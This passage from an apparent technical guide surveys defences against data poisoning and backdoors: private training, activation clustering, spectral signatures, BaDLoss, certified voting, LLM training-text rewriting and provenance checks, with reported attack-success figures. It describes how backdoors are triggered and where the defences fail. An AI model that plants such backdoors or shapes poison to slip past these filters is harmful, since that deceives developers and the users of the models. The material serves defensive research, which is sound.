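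| Poisoned sentences | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, private training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% |

Private training looks like an excellent defence at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but useless at 5%. It limits the influence of each example, but thousands of poisoned sentences can still pull the weights in the same direction. At 0.01%, the defended model's low attack success rate is weak evidence that the defence works, because the attack was already unreliable without it. In another set of five undefended runs at that poisoning rate, attack success ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%, so a single run could have been misleading.

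A similar plan for the sign classifier could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider can add labelled photographs to the web-collected data but can't touch the code or weights. The aim is to make stop signs with a sticker read as speed limits. |
| Attacks | A visible patch with false labels, and a faint picture blended over the whole image |
| Poisoning rates | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with the number of photographs recorded |
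| Repeats | Five random starts for each combination |
| Baselines | Clean data with and without the defence, and poisoned data without it |
| Measures | Clean accuracy for every class, and attack success rate |
| Pass mark, set in advance | Attack success below 5% in every run, at all rates the attacker could plausibly reach |

The plan includes a blended picture as a trigger because most defences in BackdoorBench easily removed the basic patch. The models trained on clean data are the baseline for results on triggered photographs. Those trained on clean data with the defence also show how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

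Testing two attacks at four poisoning rates with five random starts, each with and without the defence, takes 80 training runs. The clean baselines add ten. A developer who can't do all 90 could start with one attack and no defence, which takes 25 runs including five clean baselines. That would at least show whether the pipeline is vulnerable to that attack. The poisoned data and models should stay in separate storage so that nobody trains on them or releases them by mistake.

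### Filtering the training data

A developer whose pipeline fails the test can try to filter out poisoned examples before the final training run. But Vassilev and colleagues report that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. If every speed limit sign in one town has the same sticker, for example, no one can tell from the data alone whether an attacker put it there. Each filter therefore relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, and fails when an attack doesn't fit that assumption.

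Activation clustering trains a model on the suspect data and records the features that its last layer receives for each image. It then checks, one class at a time, whether the features fall into two groups. Among the images labelled "speed limit", real speed limit signs might form one group and mislabelled stop signs with stickers might form the other. The method deletes the smaller group, and the developer retrains on the rest. If an attacker supplied more than half of a class, this would delete the clean images.

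Spectral signatures uses the same features but doesn't need two separate groups. For each class, it finds the direction u in which the features vary most and gives each image x a score

score(x) = |u · (f(x) − μ)|

where f(x) is the image's list of features and μ is the class average. If the poison causes much of the variation, poisoned images get high scores. In the version that Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested, the filter removes the top 15% of images. If there are only a few poisoned images, u may instead reflect something harmless, such as differences in lighting.

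According to Vassilev and colleagues, such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. They also cite experiments in which both methods failed against correct-label backdoors in malware detectors.

Several attackers may poison the same dataset. Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and the models learned all of them with little loss of clean accuracy. The team tried six existing defences and found none satisfactory. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven backdoors still worked almost every time, and the method failed on the traffic signs. The team used the defences' default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results.

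Their own filter, BaDLoss, tracks the loss on every training image over 30 epochs and compares it with the loss on 250 images known to be clean. Some backdoors are easier to learn than ordinary images and others are harder, so it removes images whose loss is unusual in either direction. With BaDLoss, average attack success was 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs, compared with averages of 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences.

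BaDLoss discards 40% of the training data. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least four-fifths of the discarded images were clean. Alex and colleagues report only a minor loss of overall accuracy, but accuracy could fall more on rare kinds of image. Armory's measure of filter bias would be a useful check for this.

### Certified training

Certified training can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples, whatever they look like, will not change an answer. Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, trains each of its models on a separate group of examples.

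If each example goes into only one group, and adding it doesn't move any others, then m added examples can change at most m votes. Each changed vote can take one vote from the leading answer and give one to the runner-up. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer can't change as long as

2m < n₁ − n₂

Suppose 100 models vote on a sign, with 70 votes for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for "warning". The lead is 50 votes, so 24 poisoned photographs can't change the answer. This guarantee covers both backdoors and targeted poisoning.

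Splitting 50,000 photographs into 100 groups leaves each model only 500 to train on, so it will usually be less accurate than one trained on the whole set. The guarantee also offers little protection to developers who collect data from the web, where an attacker may be able to add far more than 24 photographs. It fails if all 100 models start from the same tampered pretrained weights, because one attack could then change every vote.

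### Rewriting the training text

Developers of language models can have another model rewrite the training text to try to remove triggers and harmful answers. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) search a trusted collection for harmless texts similar to each training example. They give the rewriting model the example, with these texts as a guide, and then fine-tune on the rewritten version.

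In tests of five backdoor attacks on four models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, rewriting the training data with harmless texts lowered average attack success from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless texts lowered it only to 40.2%, and CleanGen, the best of the defences that didn't use rewriting, lowered it to 49.0%. In a timing test, rewriting increased the total time for preparing the data, training and running the model from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. When an ordinary instruction dataset was rewritten, the models' average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose slightly.

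Rewriting also helped against poison without a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training on data in which 2% of the examples were malicious, and 72.0% after. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4% after training.

A backdoor that works 30.7% of the time is still dangerous. Halloran and Bhatt prove that the harmless texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much, and their main experiments don't include an attacker who prepares for rewriting. A rewriter that preserves a text's meaning also tends to preserve any poison in that meaning. Other researchers have found poison that survives rewriting, including Phantom Transfer and most of the planted company claims in Graf and colleagues' study.

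The rewriting model also becomes part of the pipeline. Halloran and Bhatt used an "abliterated" model from Hugging Face, so a developer who copies this setup lets a model with altered weights write all of the fine-tuning data.

### Checking where data and weights come from

Provenance measures record where data and weights came from and whether anyone has changed them since, so they don't require judging what poison looks like.

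| Measure | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes published with a dataset | Files that changed after the publisher listed them | Files that were already poisoned when the publisher listed them |
| Digitally signed weights | Files that someone altered after signing, or that come from someone without the publisher's key | A backdoor that the publisher planted, or learned from poisoned data without knowing |
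| Records of each example's source | Sources that supply an unusual share of the data, or that later turn out to be malicious | An attacker who uses many accounts or a trusted source |
| Reviewed and fixed versions of training code | Unapproved changes to the code, such as an altered loss calculation | A malicious change that the reviewers missed |

The loan company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could sign its backdoored classifier, and the bank would find the signature valid. Signatures are still useful because they stop an outsider from replacing the file and show whom to hold responsible.

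Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a very large training set may be very difficult, even with filtering. They suggest treating the model as an untrusted part of the system, so that a bad output can do only limited harm. For instance, a coding assistant that can't run commands without approval is less useful to an attacker who has planted a backdoor in it. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing and provenance checks with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use, because no single safeguard is enough.

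### One toolkit or several

A developer following all this advice would need an evasion library, a backdoor suite and separate code for several of the defences. Waheed and colleagues argue for a single library, because a defence against one danger can reduce or worsen another. In their experiment, for example, private training, which protects the privacy of people in the training data, also stopped small backdoor attacks. More worryingly, Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training improved evasion scores but made some backdoors more effective, which a team testing only for evasion would miss.

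Amulet, a library by Waheed and colleagues, covers evasion, poisoning, model theft, privacy and fairness. It is designed for consistency but has to make an exception for poisoning attacks, which take a dataset instead of a model. Adding support for text required only three kinds of new component. The team also compared 11 existing libraries, using criteria they chose themselves, and found that none could measure these side effects.

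However, a library that covers everything may cover each part thinly. Waheed and colleagues chose breadth over depth for Amulet, which has one evasion attack (projected gradient descent) and two backdoor attacks (one for images and one for text). Both backdoor attacks follow the basic *BadNets* approach, so a developer whose model passed Amulet's poisoning test could be more overconfident than one who knew they had not tested for poisoning. Specialised suites such as BackdoorBench offer many more attacks, and their developers only have to keep up with one field.

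The two approaches can work together, as in Armory, although its awkward settings show that joining tools takes work. A shared program could train the models, call attacks from specialised libraries and put all the scores in one report. Evasion libraries could make a much smaller change right away by adding the line "poisoning and backdoors: not tested" to their results.
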